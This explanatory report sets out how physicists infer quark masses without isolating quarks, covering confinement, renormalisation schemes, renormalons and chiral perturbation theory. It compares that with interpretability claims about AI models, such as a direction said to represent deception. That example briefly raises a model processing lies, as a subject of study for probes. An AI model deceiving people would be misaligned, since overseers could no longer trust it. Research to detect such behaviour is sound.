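# Inferring the properties of components that cannot be isolated: quark masses and the internal representations of AI models

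## Hidden components in protons and in neural networks

Quarks are the particles that make up protons and neutrons. No experiment has isolated one, so physicists infer a mass for each of the six known kinds from the behaviour of the larger particles that contain quarks. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, also make claims about hidden components. They may report, for example, that a certain pattern of numbers inside a language model represents the city of Paris, or an intention to deceive. These researchers can read every number inside a model, but they have no theory of what the numbers mean that is comparable to physicists' well-tested theory of quarks. This report describes the conditions that make the quark inference trustworthy, and which of them claims about AI models now meet.

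### Quarks and confinement

By the early 1960s experimenters had found a large and growing number of *hadrons*, particles that feel the strong nuclear force, such as the proton, the pion and the kaon. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman sorted them into families of eight and ten in 1961, and in 1964 Gell-Mann and George Zweig each proposed that the families exist because hadrons consist of a few simpler particles, now called quarks. *The Discovery of Quarks* (Riordan, 1992) describes the scheme. Three kinds of quark, called up, down and strange, were enough to account for the hadrons known at the time. A proton contains two ups and a down, a neutron contains one up and two downs, and a meson such as the pion contains a quark and an antiquark. The up quark has 2/3 of the proton's electric charge and the other two have −1/3, so the proton's charge is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and the neutron's is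 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Experimenters later found three heavier kinds, called charm, bottom and top.

The theory of quarks, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), took shape in the early 1970s. In QCD, particles called gluons carry the strong force between quarks, much as photons carry the electric force between charges. The mass of each kind of quark is an adjustable parameter that the theory does not predict, so physicists have to determine it from data.

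Quarks occur only inside hadrons, which physicists call *confinement*. Soper (2026), in *From the quark parton model to QCD*, explains it with the Lund string model. The electric field between two charges spreads out and weakens with distance, but the field between a quark and an antiquark gathers into a narrow tube with a roughly fixed energy per unit of length. Pulling the two apart therefore adds energy to the tube until there is enough to create a new quark and antiquark. The tube then breaks, with one of the new particles at each loose end, leaving two mesons and no free quark. Numerical solutions of QCD reproduce the steady rise of energy with distance, but nobody has yet proved mathematically that QCD confines quarks.

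Sixty years of searches have found no confirmed free quark. A free quark should be easy to notice, because no number of electrons could cancel its fractional charge. *QCD, from its inception to its stubbornly unsolved problems* (2019) mentions dozens of attempts to find one. Peter Franken and his collaborators examined oysters, reasoning that an animal that filters so much seawater would collect any atom with a fractional charge. Another group reported a metal ball with a charge of 0.337 times the electron's, but nobody could reproduce the result. In *Large bulk matter search for fractional charge particles* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues tested drops of silicone oil and set an upper limit of 1.17 × 10⁻²² fractionally charged particles per proton or neutron.

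*Free Quark Searches* (2026), from the Particle Data Group, which compiles the standard tables of particle properties, lists no evidence for freely moving quarks. It notes that top quarks decay before they have time to form a hadron, and that quarks in quark-gluon plasma, an extremely hot state of matter, are not tied to individual hadrons. Experimenters still cannot isolate a single quark and weigh it in either case.

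### Why nobody can weigh a quark

The electron shows what is missing, since it does occur alone. In a uniform magnetic field an electron moves in a circle, and the number of turns per second, its cyclotron frequency, is

ν = qB / 2πm,

where q is the charge, B the strength of the field and m the mass. An experimenter who measures this frequency for electrons and then for protons in the same field can divide one by the other. The field drops out, and the ratio of the masses remains. Sturm, Köhler and colleagues (2014), in *High-precision measurement of the atomic mass of the electron*, trace the method to a 1980 experiment with a precision of about 0.2 parts per million.

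It would be too simple, though, to say that physicists measure electrons directly and quarks indirectly. The last direct cyclotron measurement in the history that Sturm and colleagues give dates from 1995. Electrons are so light that even slight motion shifts their frequency through relativistic effects, and more precise values come from a detour. Sturm and colleagues attached a single electron to a bare carbon nucleus and measured two frequencies: that of the whole ion circling in the field (ν_c) and that of the electron's spin precessing in the same field (ν_L). The mass follows from

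m_e = (g/2) · (e/q) · (ν_c/ν_L) · m_ion,

where e is the elementary charge, q and m_ion are the charge and mass of the ion, and g describes the magnetism of the bound electron. They took g from a calculation in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge. Their result has a relative uncertainty of 3 × 10⁻¹¹, thirteen times smaller than that of the reference value at the time.

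So a very precise electron mass may also depend on a bound particle and a theory. But the electron can also be removed from the ion and held in a trap by itself, and older direct measurements provide a coarser check on the theoretical result. Quark masses can't be checked this way because no one can measure the cyclotron frequency of a free quark. Dividing the proton's mass by three doesn't give a quark's mass either, because most of the proton's mass comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside it. In *Quark Masses*, written for the Particle Data Group, Barnett, Lellouch and Manohar (2023) explain that physicists must therefore determine quark masses through their influence on hadrons, and that any value must come with the theoretical framework that defines it, including a renormalisation scheme.

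### How physicists came to accept quarks

At first, few physicists thought that quarks were real. As Riordan recounts, Gell-Mann himself wrote in 1964 that looking for them with the most powerful accelerators would help "reassure us of the nonexistence of real quarks". After repeated searches found none, most of his colleagues came to regard quarks as useful mathematics.

Opinion began to shift with experiments that physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) ran between 1967 and 1973. They fired electrons at protons and counted how many scattered at a given angle and energy. When the proton stayed whole, the count fell very steeply as the electron transferred more momentum, which suggested that the proton was soft and diffuse. When the proton shattered, the count fell far more slowly. The group could not interpret this immediately,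 because electrons also lose energy by emitting photons as they recoil or pass through the target. According to Riordan, it took until the spring of 1968 to calculate the corrections and establish that this radiation did not explain the higher counts.

The SLAC theorist James Bjorken had argued that, at high energies, the results should depend on a single ratio, x = Q²/2Mν. Here Q² is the squared momentum transfer, M the proton's mass and ν the energy that the electron loses. The data followed this pattern, and in August 1968 Richard Feynman gave it a physical meaning. If the proton contains pointlike constituents, which he called partons, then x is the fraction of the proton's momentum that the struck parton carries, and the measured curve is

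F₂(x) = Σ Qᵢ² x fᵢ(x),

where Qᵢ is the charge of parton type i and fᵢ(x) the probability density of finding one with momentum fraction x. One might object that a tightly bound parton should not behave like a free particle. Soper answers with relativity. Seen from a frame in which the proton moves very fast, time dilation slows the partons' interactions with one another, while the encounter with the electron is over almost at once. For that short time the parton is effectively free.

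This was evidence for constituents, but other models could also produce the pattern, and nothing yet identified the partons as quarks. Further measurements favoured constituents with spin 1/2, as quarks have, and contradicted a model in which short-lived mesons mediate the collision. Models in which the electron scatters diffractively off the whole particle implied equal scattering from neutrons and protons. But the measured ratio of neutron to proton scattering fell from about 1 at low x to about 0.3 at high x, just inside the range of 0.25 to 4 that the quark charges permit.

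Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, then tested the charges in another way. Neutrinos have no electric charge and scatter through the weak force, so quark charges affect the electron results but not the neutrino results. The average squared charge of an up and a down quark is (4/9 + 1/9)/2 = 5/18. The neutrino curve should therefore equal the electron curve times 18/5, and it did, within the larger errors of the neutrino data.

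*QCD at 50* (2024) acknowledges that several steps of interpretation lay between the scattering data and the theory, and that both sides of the comparison were imprecise at first. Physicists also had to explain why quarks seemed to move freely inside protons yet never came out. In 1973 theorists at Harvard and Princeton showed that the force in QCD-type theories weakens at short distances. This made it plausible that quarks were loosely bound inside a proton, and physicists expected the force to become very strong at larger distances.

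In November 1974 teams at Brookhaven National Laboratory and SLAC announced a new particle with a mass of about 3.1 GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is slightly more than the proton's mass in energy units). They had found a charm quark bound to its antiquark, the first known state of *charmonium*. The charmonium states formed a series much like that of positronium, an electron bound to its antiparticle. The new quark also raised a ratio that theorists could calculate, the rate at which colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons divided by the rate at which they produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron. Soper gives this ratio as three times the sum of the squared quark charges, which is 3 × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 2 below the energy threshold for producing charm quarks and 10/3 well above it. The factor of three counts the "colours", the strong-force charges that each quark can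 have. The SLAC results agreed reasonably well with these values and were far from those calculated without the factor of three.

The next evidence came from jets. When a collision sends a quark and an antiquark flying apart, each turns into a narrow spray of hadrons, called a jet. Hadrons form through only small exchanges of momentum, so the jet keeps roughly the direction and energy of the original quark. Physicists saw such jets in 1975, and in 1979 they saw a third jet, from a gluon, at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022) discusses charmonium and the three-jet events among the milestones that won over sceptics. Riordan dates general acceptance of quarks to the mid-1970s, more than ten years after the original proposal.

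By 1973, four kinds of scattering experiment, involving three different forces, had pointed to constituents inside the proton, though none had isolated a quark. Together they were strong evidence because physicists had to use the same short list of charges and spins to explain them all, and a wrong value would probably have contradicted the results of at least one experiment.

### What is hidden in an AI model

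A neural network is a long calculation that converts its input, such as a piece of text, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using *weights*, which are fixed once training ends. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular input are the network's *activations*. Anyone who has the model's files can read every weight and activation. They can also perform an *intervention* by changing an activation partway through the calculation and observing the effect on the output. Developers and users of openly published models have this access, but people who can only chat with a commercial system do not.

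Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the resulting situation a "peculiar reversal of the sciences". Natural scientists look for mathematics that describes what they observe. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, researchers have the complete mathematical description from the start and do experiments to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers have to posit and discover the variables worth knowing about, "like subatomic particles in physics", and that these variables are generally not individual weights or neurons.

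Consider the claim that a certain direction represents deception. The activations at one layer form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which one can treat as a point in a space of n dimensions. A direction in that space is another list, v, and the score

s = v · a = Σ vᵢaᵢ

measures how far the activations extend along it. Researchers can compute s as accurately as they like. Suppose that it is high whenever the model processes a lie. They must still infer that the score tracks deception, when it might track fiction, hostility or the mere mention of lying. They must also infer that the model uses this direction in producing its answers. The numbers themselves settle neither point.

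A *feature* is a property that researchers take a model to represent, and they usually identify it with a direction of this sort. In a well-known early example cited in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". But usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things that people call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires a feature both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it, but leaves its exact mathematical form open.

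Three other terms come up constantly:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, the model may not use it.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers can then push the original model along one of these directions.
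- A *circuit* is a part of the network that, according to its discoverers, produces a given behaviour. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) associates circuits with the most ambitious aim in the field, which is to find the precise algorithm that connects input to behaviour.

### Access without a theory

QCD connects a quark's mass to measurable quantities. For example, changing the strange quark's mass in the equations changes the calculated mass of the kaon. AI researchers have no equations for calculating what a model will do from a parameter such as "how strongly this model represents deception". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic about theory but acknowledges that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

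AI researchers have a considerable advantage over physicists, who can change the mass of a quark only in a calculation. An AI researcher can delete a direction from the real model and run it again. Some narrow claims about cause and effect may therefore not need a theory. For example, if deleting the direction changes the model's answers, then the direction affected them. But to conclude that the model has become less deceptive, the researcher has to interpret the change, and researchers still lack a theory for doing that.

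A quark mass and a claim about a model's internal representations therefore face the same questions, which are best taken in this order:

1. **Is the quantity defined?** A quark mass has a definite value only within a stated scheme. "Represents deception" needs a definition precise enough for an experiment to show that the claim is false.
2. **Does the evidence allow only one answer?** *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) holds that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. For quarks, the corresponding worry is that different sets of masses might fit the same hadrons.
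3. **What stays the same when the description changes?** Barnett and colleagues point out that in QCD alone the ratio of two quark masses does not depend on the scheme. It is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a feature.
4. **Do independent results agree, within honestly stated uncertainties?** Electron and neutrino scattering did. Two probes that share training data would be a much weaker pair of witnesses.
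5. **Does the number describe the object or the instrument?** The SLAC group spent months separating the proton's structure from the radiation of their own electrons. A probe or a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, and some of what it finds may come from its own training.

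## Defining the mass of a quark that is never free

Physicists use two very different masses for the up and down quarks. *Quark models*, which simplify a proton to three slowly moving quarks, give each quark a mass of about 350 MeV (1,000 MeV make one GeV). *Quarks* (2024), the Particle Data Group's summary table, lists their masses in QCD as 2.16 MeV for the up quark and 4.70 MeV for the down quark. Both sets of values can be right because they use different definitions of mass.

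### Two masses for the up quark

The larger figure is the *constituent mass*. The constituent masses of the three quarks in a proton add up to 1,050 MeV, fairly close to the proton's 938 MeV, and in a quark model the difference comes from forces between the quarks. Modellers choose the constituent masses so that the model reproduces the properties of hadrons.

The smaller figure is the mass in the *Lagrangian*, the expression from which all the equations of QCD follow:

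L = Σ q̄ (iγ·D − m_q) q − ½ tr G_μν G^μν.

The sum runs over the six kinds of quark, each with its own mass parameter m_q. Here q is the field of one kind of quark, D describes how it moves and interacts with gluons, and G is the gluon field. By this definition, the masses of two up quarks and a down quark add up to about 9 MeV, or 1% of the proton's mass.

QCD provides no calculation that starts from 350 MeV, subtracts the energy of the surrounding gluons and arrives at 2 MeV. If every m_q were zero, left-handed and right-handed quarks would be separate kinds of particle in the equations, a property called chiral symmetry. (A massless particle is right-handed if its spin points along its motion and left-handed if its spin points against it.) The strong force breaks this symmetry by itself, so even a massless quark would behave inside a hadron as if it had a mass of several hundred MeV. A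 constituent mass roughly represents this effect as a single number.

Barnett and colleagues therefore hold that constituent masses make sense only within a particular quark model and cannot be related to m_q. The constituent mass does not appear in the QCD Lagrangian, and a model with different forces between the quarks would need different constituent masses to fit the same hadrons.

### Removing the infinities

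The Lagrangian mass needs a further definition before it has a value. A quark continually emits and reabsorbs gluons, and this contributes to its mass. The contributions from gluons of every possible momentum add up to infinity. Physicists remove this infinity with a procedure called *renormalisation*.

The first step is to make the sum finite artificially, usually by calculating in 4 − 2ε spacetime dimensions instead of four. The infinity then appears as a term proportional to 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The second step is to write the original parameter in the Lagrangian, the *bare mass* m₀, as a finite mass multiplied by a factor that absorbs the 1/ε term. A renormalisation scheme is a rule for what else that factor absorbs.

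Marquard, Smirnov and colleagues (2015), in *Quark mass relations to four-loop order in perturbative QCD*, compare two such rules. In *minimal subtraction* the factor absorbs the infinite terms and nothing more. The modified version, MS-bar, also absorbs a fixed constant that always accompanies 1/ε. To first order in α_s, the number that measures the strength of the strong force, the MS-bar mass m(μ) satisfies

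m₀ = m(μ) [1 − (α_s/π)(1/ε) + …].

The *on-shell* rule requires the mass to play the role that it would play for a free particle. The factor then has to absorb some finite terms as well:

m₀ = M [1 − (α_s/π)(1/ε + 4/3 + ln(μ²/M²)) + …].

Here M is the pole mass, and μ is the renormalisation scale, a reference energy that the calculation introduces. The bare mass is the same in both equations, so dividing one by the other cancels the infinity and leaves

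M = m(μ) [1 + (α_s/π)(4/3 + ln(μ²/m²)) + …].

The two masses differ by a finite, calculable amount. The on-shell mass includes more of the gluons' effect. In MS-bar, that extra part appears in the corrections physicists add when they use the mass to make predictions. The choice between the schemes is a matter of convenience, and the Particle Data Group uses MS-bar for its tables.

### A mass that changes with scale

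The MS-bar mass depends on μ, so a published value must state the scale as well as the scheme. *Quarks* gives the up, down and strange masses at 2 GeV, and the charm and bottom masses each at a scale equal to the mass itself. The mass changes with scale according to the equation

μ² dm/dμ² = −γ(α_s) m,

where

γ(α_s) = 4 (α_s/4π) + (202/3 − 20N_L/9)(α_s/4π)² + …

and N_L is the number of kinds of quark lighter than μ. The minus sign means that the mass falls as the scale rises. Physicists call this *running*. Nothing happens to the quark itself: a change of μ moves part of the gluon effect out of the mass and into the separately calculated corrections, or back again.

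For example, the charm quark's MS-bar mass is about 1.28 GeV at a scale of 1.28 GeV, where α_s is about 0.389. The first term of γ is then 0.389/π = 0.124, and the second adds 0.058 with N_L = 3. On these two terms alone, the mass initially falls at a rate of about 18% per unit increase in ln μ². The fall slows at higher scales because α_s decreases.

Physicists solve the equation for the mass together with a similar one for α_s, and include more terms. *FLAG Review 2024* (2024), an assessment of results from numerical QCD, uses a five-loop calculation, meaning one that includes terms up to the fifth power of α_s. It gives a ratio of 0.7739 ± 0.0060 between the charm mass at 3 GeV and the charm mass at its own scale. Therefore

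m_c(3 GeV) = 0.7739 × 1.28 GeV ≈ 0.99 GeV.

As a check, ln μ² increases by 1.70 between the two scales, so a constant γ of 0.15 would give e^(−0.15 × 1.70) ≈ 0.77. A value of 0.15 is a reasonable average for γ, which starts near 0.2 and falls.

Charm quark masses of 1.28 GeV in one paper and 0.99 GeV in another agree completely once they are converted to the same scale. Converting a value at 3 GeV down to the charm quark's own scale adds an uncertainty of about 0.8%, or 10 MeV, because the strength of the strong force is imperfectly known. The number of terms in the equation matters less. *Determination of the charm quark mass in lattice QCD with 2+1 flavours* (2021) compares four-loop and five-loop running and finds that the ambiguities from this step are much smaller than the total error. Barnett and colleagues suggest that it may eventually be better to quote the charm mass at a higher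 scale, where α_s is smaller and the formulas work better.

The bottom quark's mass also runs. *b-Quark Mass* (Navas, 2025) lists separate determinations of 4.513 GeV at a scale of 3 GeV, 3.609 GeV at 10 GeV and 2.60 GeV at the mass of the Higgs boson, about 125 GeV. The last comes from Higgs boson decay rates and tests the running equation across a wide range of energy. Converted to the bottom quark's own scale, it becomes 3.94 GeV, with an uncertainty of +0.46 and −0.40 GeV. This agrees with the average of 4.183 GeV from all methods, but the test is weak because the uncertainty is more than 10%.

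A complete statement of an MS-bar mass also includes the number of kinds of quark in the theory. Barnett and colleagues find that light-quark masses rise by only about 0.3% when converted from a theory with three kinds to one with four. This change is well within the uncertainties they quote, so most users can ignore it.

### Why the pole mass fails

Physicists can define the electron's mass without choosing an arbitrary scale. A function called the *propagator* describes how a particle travels from one place to another. It becomes infinite when the particle's energy E and momentum p satisfy E² − p² = m² (in units where the speed of light is 1), the relation that a freely moving particle obeys. Mathematicians call such a point a pole, and the pole mass is the value of m at which it occurs.

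The same definition appears to work for a quark as long as physicists use *perturbation theory*, in which they calculate a quantity as a series in powers of α_s and stop after a few terms. At every order of the series, the propagator has a pole at a finite position. But the complete propagator has no pole, as Barnett and colleagues point out, because a confined quark never travels freely. The pole mass of a quark is therefore a feature of the approximation. Beneke and Braun (1994), in *Heavy Quark Effective Theory beyond Perturbation Theory*, conclude that the concept has no natural extension beyond perturbation theory.

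This might seem a purely philosophical complaint, but it shows up in the numbers. Barnett and colleagues give the relation between the pole mass and the MS-bar mass of the bottom quark as

M_b = m_b(m_b) × (1 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03),

where each successive term comes from a higher power of α_s. With m_b(m_b) = 4.18 GeV, the pole mass is about 4.9 GeV to this order. In a useful series the terms soon become negligible. These are shrinking slowly, and all have the same sign, so they never offset one another.

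Later terms are worse. Beneke (2021), in *Pole mass renormalon and its ramifications*, works out the series for bottom and charm, using known coefficients for the first four corrections and estimating the rest from a formula for their growth:

| Contribution | Bottom quark (GeV) | Charm quark (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| MS-bar mass | 4.200 | 1.280 |
| First correction | 0.400 | 0.211 |
| Second | 0.199 | 0.202 |
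| Third | 0.145 | 0.282 |
| Fourth | 0.135 | 0.510 |
| Fifth (estimated) | 0.177 | 1.259 |
| Sixth (estimated) | 0.284 | 3.798 |

The corrections stop shrinking at the fourth for the bottom quark and at the second for the charm quark. Adding more terms after that makes the answer worse. For charm, the first four corrections together nearly double the mass, so the charm pole mass is of little practical use.

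### Renormalons

The growth in the table is an example of a *renormalon*, a pattern in which the coefficients of a series grow roughly as

rₙ ≈ K aⁿ n!,

where K and a are constants and n! = 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. Each extra order also brings another factor of α_s, which makes the terms smaller at first. But each term is about a·α_s·n times the one before, so the terms start to grow once n exceeds 1/(a·α_s). Putting Beneke's values into this rule gives a turning point of about 3.4 for the bottom quark and 1.8 for charm, close to the fourth and second corrections in the table.

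A divergent series can still be useful. Beneke explains in *Renormalons* that the error usually follows the size of the terms, so stopping at the smallest term gives the best available answer. The size of that term roughly measures the accuracy the series can reach. For the bottom quark, that term is 135 MeV.

The factorial comes from gluons of low momentum. Each additional order of the calculation contributes another logarithm of the gluon's momentum k, and for a large number of logarithms

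∫₀^λ lnⁿ(k²/μ²) dk ≈ (−2)ⁿ n!,

where λ is an upper limit on the momentum. The logarithm is large in size when k is close to zero, so higher orders give more and more weight to gluons with very little momentum. At order n + 1 the typical momentum is about the quark's mass times e⁻ⁿ. For the fourth correction to the bottom mass, that is 4.2 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.21 GeV. This is about the energy, known as Λ_QCD, at which the strong force becomes too strong for perturbation theory. *The MSR Mass and the O(Λ_QCD) Renormalon Sum Rule* (2017) puts Λ_QCD at 200 to 300 MeV. The series therefore goes wrong at the point where it begins to rely on gluons that it cannot describe.

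There is also a physical way to see the problem. The mass of a meson that contains one heavy quark is approximately

M_meson = M_Q + Λ̄ + …,

where M_Q is the pole mass of the heavy quark and Λ̄ is the energy of everything else. The low-momentum gluons around the heavy quark belong partly to its own field and partly to the rest of the meson. An experimenter can measure the total, but no experiment separates the two parts. For a free electron this difficulty does not arise, since there is no "everything else".

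One might hope that a cleverer way of adding up the series would remove the ambiguity. *Borel summation* is the standard method for series that grow factorially. It divides each coefficient by a factorial, sums the resulting series, and then reverses the division by means of an integral. For the pole mass, the function inside the integral becomes infinite at a point along the route. Going around that point on one side or the other gives two different formal answers, which leads to an ambiguity of

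δM = (πN / 2|β₀|) Λ_QCD.

Here β₀ describes how quickly α_s changes with energy, and N is a constant that Beneke estimates from the known terms. In a theory with three light quarks, N is about 0.54 and the whole factor multiplying Λ_QCD is about 1.2. If Λ_QCD is 200 to 300 MeV, the ambiguity is roughly 240 to 350 MeV. Another convention divides this by π, giving 75 to 110 MeV.

Published figures vary partly because they use different conventions. *Extending the Kinetic Mass to Higher Orders in 1/m_Q* (2026) puts the ambiguity at a few hundred MeV. *Precise determination of the bottom-quark on-shell mass* (2024) reports an uncertainty of about 100 MeV in the four-loop relation, based on how much the result changes with the choice of scale. By any of these measures, the bottom quark's pole mass is far less certain than its MS-bar mass, for which Navas gives an error of 7 MeV. For the up and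 down quarks, the ambiguity is many times larger than the mass.

### Definitions that avoid the problem

Physicists have responded by defining *short-distance masses*, which leave out the gluons that cause the problem. The MS-bar mass is one of these, but it is a poor choice for some calculations about slowly moving heavy quarks. It differs from the pole mass by an amount proportional to the quark's mass, which makes the corrections large even in the first few orders.

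The *1S mass* solves this for the bottom quark. It is half the mass that perturbation theory gives for the lowest bound state of a bottom quark and its antiquark with their spins aligned. That calculated mass is the sum of the pole masses of the quark and antiquark and their binding energy. The ambiguous contribution from low-momentum gluons appears in the pole masses and the binding energy with opposite signs, so it cancels in the sum. Barnett and colleagues give a 1S mass of 4.65 ± 0.03 GeV.

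A second approach subtracts the low-momentum gluons explicitly. The *potential-subtracted* mass uses the force between a heavy quark and its antiquark to calculate how much gluons with momentum below a chosen limit μ_f contribute, and removes that amount from the pole mass:

m_PS(μ_f) = M − δm(μ_f), with δm(μ_f) = (4α_s/3π) μ_f + ….

For a bottom quark with α_s = 0.2246 and μ_f = 2 GeV, the first term of the subtraction is 0.19 GeV. This cuts the first correction in Beneke's series from 0.400 to 0.210 GeV. The effect on later terms is more striking. The relation to the MS-bar mass becomes

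4.200 + 0.210 + 0.080 + 0.032 + 0.000 GeV,

whereas the pole-mass series still has a fourth correction of 0.135 GeV. The improvement comes at the price of another arbitrary choice, since the value of m_PS depends on μ_f.

Other short-distance definitions include the kinetic, renormalon-subtracted, jet and MSR masses, all of which appear in *On the Light Massive Flavor Dependence of the Large Order Asymptotic Behavior* (2017), and the minimal renormalon-subtracted mass that Barnett and colleagues mention. Values for the same bottom quark spread over more than 1 GeV:

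| Definition | Bottom mass (GeV) |
|---|---|
| MS-bar at 10 GeV | 3.61 |
| MS-bar at its own scale | 4.18 |
| Potential-subtracted, μ_f = 2 GeV | 4.53 |
| Kinetic, at 1 GeV | 4.55 |
| 1S | 4.65 |
| Pole, two-loop formula | 4.78 |
| Pole, three-loop formula | about 4.9 |

The last two rows use the same definition and differ only in the number of terms, so their disagreement means that a single quantity has not been determined precisely. Differences in definition explain most of the disagreement among the other rows.

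### What conversion costs

Experimental groups often extract a quark mass in whichever scheme suits their data, and someone then has to convert it to MS-bar for comparison. When the Particle Data Group does the conversion itself, it uses two-loop formulas. Barnett and colleagues report that three-loop formulas would lower the MS-bar bottom mass by about 35 MeV when converting from a 1S mass and by about 135 MeV when converting from a pole mass.

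Both shifts are large compared with the 7 MeV uncertainty that Navas gives for the average. However, they affect only results that have to be converted to the MS-bar mass, and many groups determine that mass directly. For example, the Particle Data Group converted a 2008 result from the Belle experiment in Japan from the 1S scheme and obtained 4.243 ± 0.049 GeV. Lowering this value by 35 MeV would give about 4.21 GeV, which is closer to the average of 4.183 GeV and within the original uncertainty.

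The difference between 35 and 135 MeV matters less than what happens at the next order. Marquard and colleagues convert a 1S mass of 4.670 GeV to MS-bar and obtain these results as they include more terms:

- one loop: 4.308 GeV
- two loops: 4.190 GeV
- three loops: 4.154 GeV
- four loops: 4.163 GeV

The successive changes are 118, 36 and 9 MeV. From these and the numerical error in their four-loop coefficient, Marquard and colleagues estimate a final conversion error of 4 to 6 MeV for the three short-distance schemes. All three schemes give exactly 4.163 GeV at four loops, but this is not independent confirmation, because Marquard and colleagues used that MS-bar value to choose the inputs. The evidence that the conversions converge is that the changes shrink quickly, whereas for the pole mass the third and fourth corrections are almost equal.

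The 1S conversion uses the pole mass only as an intermediate step, so physicists never need a numerical value for it. They write the 1S mass in terms of the pole mass and then replace the pole mass with its series in the MS-bar mass. The growing terms from the renormalon cancel, provided that physicists combine the right orders of the two series.

Conversion also requires a value for α_s. Barnett and colleagues find that the uncertainty in α_s adds an error of about 9 MeV when converting from the 1S mass and 21 MeV when converting from the pole mass. They do not include these errors in their converted values. The errors could not simply be added afterwards, because the group that determined the original mass often used α_s too, so the errors in the original mass and the conversion may be correlated.

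### When the choice of scheme is harmless

Two physicists who use different schemes should predict the same result for any experiment, apart from differences due to the terms they leave out, as long as each uses the formula that belongs to the chosen definition. For example, the decay rates of mesons containing a bottom quark often depend on the fifth power of its mass, so replacing 4.18 GeV with 4.65 GeV in the formula raises the answer by 70%. To get the right rate, which will be nearly the same as before, the physicist must also change the corrections in the formula.

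Physicists can even leave the quark mass out of their final predictions. *Alternative Treatment of the Quark Mass in the Heavy Quark Expansion* (2023) notes that a quark mass is not a physical parameter and proposes replacing it with measurable quantities in predictions about heavy-quark decays. The mass is then an intermediate step between one set of measurements and another, and although its value may depend on a convention, that convention does not affect what the detector records.

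Scheme dependence is thus harmless when a known formula connects the definitions and the terms it neglects are small. This is true of MS-bar masses at two sufficiently high scales, and of the 1S and MS-bar masses of the bottom quark. It is not true at low scales, even within MS-bar, because α_s becomes too large for the formulas to be reliable, so Barnett and colleagues quote the light-quark masses at 2 GeV and advise against going lower. The pole mass also has a formula, but its error stays at around 100 MeV or more no matter how many terms physicists calculate.

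Constituent masses are outside the system. If one quark model gives the up quark a mass of 330 MeV and another gives it 360 MeV, there is no QCD formula for checking whether the two values agree, even if both models fit the same hadrons.

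## Extracting quark masses from measured hadrons

Once physicists have chosen a scheme and a scale, they determine quark masses from data, mostly the masses of hadrons, which experimenters can measure directly. For the up, down and strange quarks, the most useful hadrons are pions and kaons, because their masses depend far more strongly on quark masses than the proton's does. Simulations in *2+1 flavor light hadron spectrum with PACS10 configurations* (Ishikawa, Ishizuka et al., 2026) imply that raising the up and down masses by 10% would raise the pion's mass by about 5%, but the proton's by only about 0.3%.

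### Mass ratios from pions and kaons

Pions and kaons are so sensitive to the quark masses because of chiral symmetry. If the up, down and strange quarks had no mass, the strong force would still break this symmetry, and a general theorem would require eight massless particles. In reality there are eight unusually light mesons (three pions, four kaons and the eta), which have some mass because the quarks do. *Chiral perturbation theory* starts from the massless case and adds the effects of the quark masses as small corrections.

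At lowest order, the square of each meson's mass is proportional to the sum of the masses of its quark and antiquark. Barnett and colleagues give the formulas as

m²(π⁰) = B(m_u + m_d)

m²(π⁺) = B(m_u + m_d) + Δ

m²(K⁰) = B(m_d + m_s)

m²(K⁺) = B(m_u + m_s) + Δ,

where B is an unknown constant and Δ is the effect of the meson's electric charge. The measured masses are 134.98 MeV for the neutral pion, 139.57 MeV for the charged pion, 497.61 MeV for the neutral kaon and 493.68 MeV for the charged kaon. The rest is arithmetic, with all results in MeV²:

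1. The two pions differ only by Δ, so Δ = 139.57² − 134.98² = 1,260.
2. The neutral pion gives B(m_u + m_d) = 134.98² = 18,220.
3. Subtracting Δ from the charged kaon's squared mass, and the result from the neutral kaon's, gives B(m_d − m_u) = 247,616 − 242,460 = 5,156.
4. Half the sum of the last two results is B·m_d = 11,688, and half their difference is B·m_u = 6,532.
5. The neutral kaon then gives B·m_s = 247,616 − 11,688 = 235,928.

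Dividing these results by one another removes B:

m_u/m_d = 6,532/11,688 = 0.56 and m_s/m_d = 235,928/11,688 = 20.2.

The method cannot determine the quark masses themselves, because doubling every quark mass and halving B would leave the predicted meson masses unchanged.

The ratios are also approximate, because the formulas leave out terms that contain products of two quark masses. The size of these terms relative to the ones kept is roughly the squared ratio of the kaon's mass (0.498 GeV) to the energy scale of chiral symmetry breaking (about 1 GeV). This is about 0.25, so Barnett and colleagues expect an error of about 25%.

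There is a simple way to see whether this estimate is reasonable. Four measured masses were enough to determine the four unknowns, B·m_u, B·m_d, B·m_s and Δ. A fifth formula,

m²(η) = B(m_u + m_d + 4m_s)/3,

then predicts an eta mass of 566 MeV without any further adjustment. The measured mass is 548 MeV. The squared masses differ by 7%, well within the expected error.

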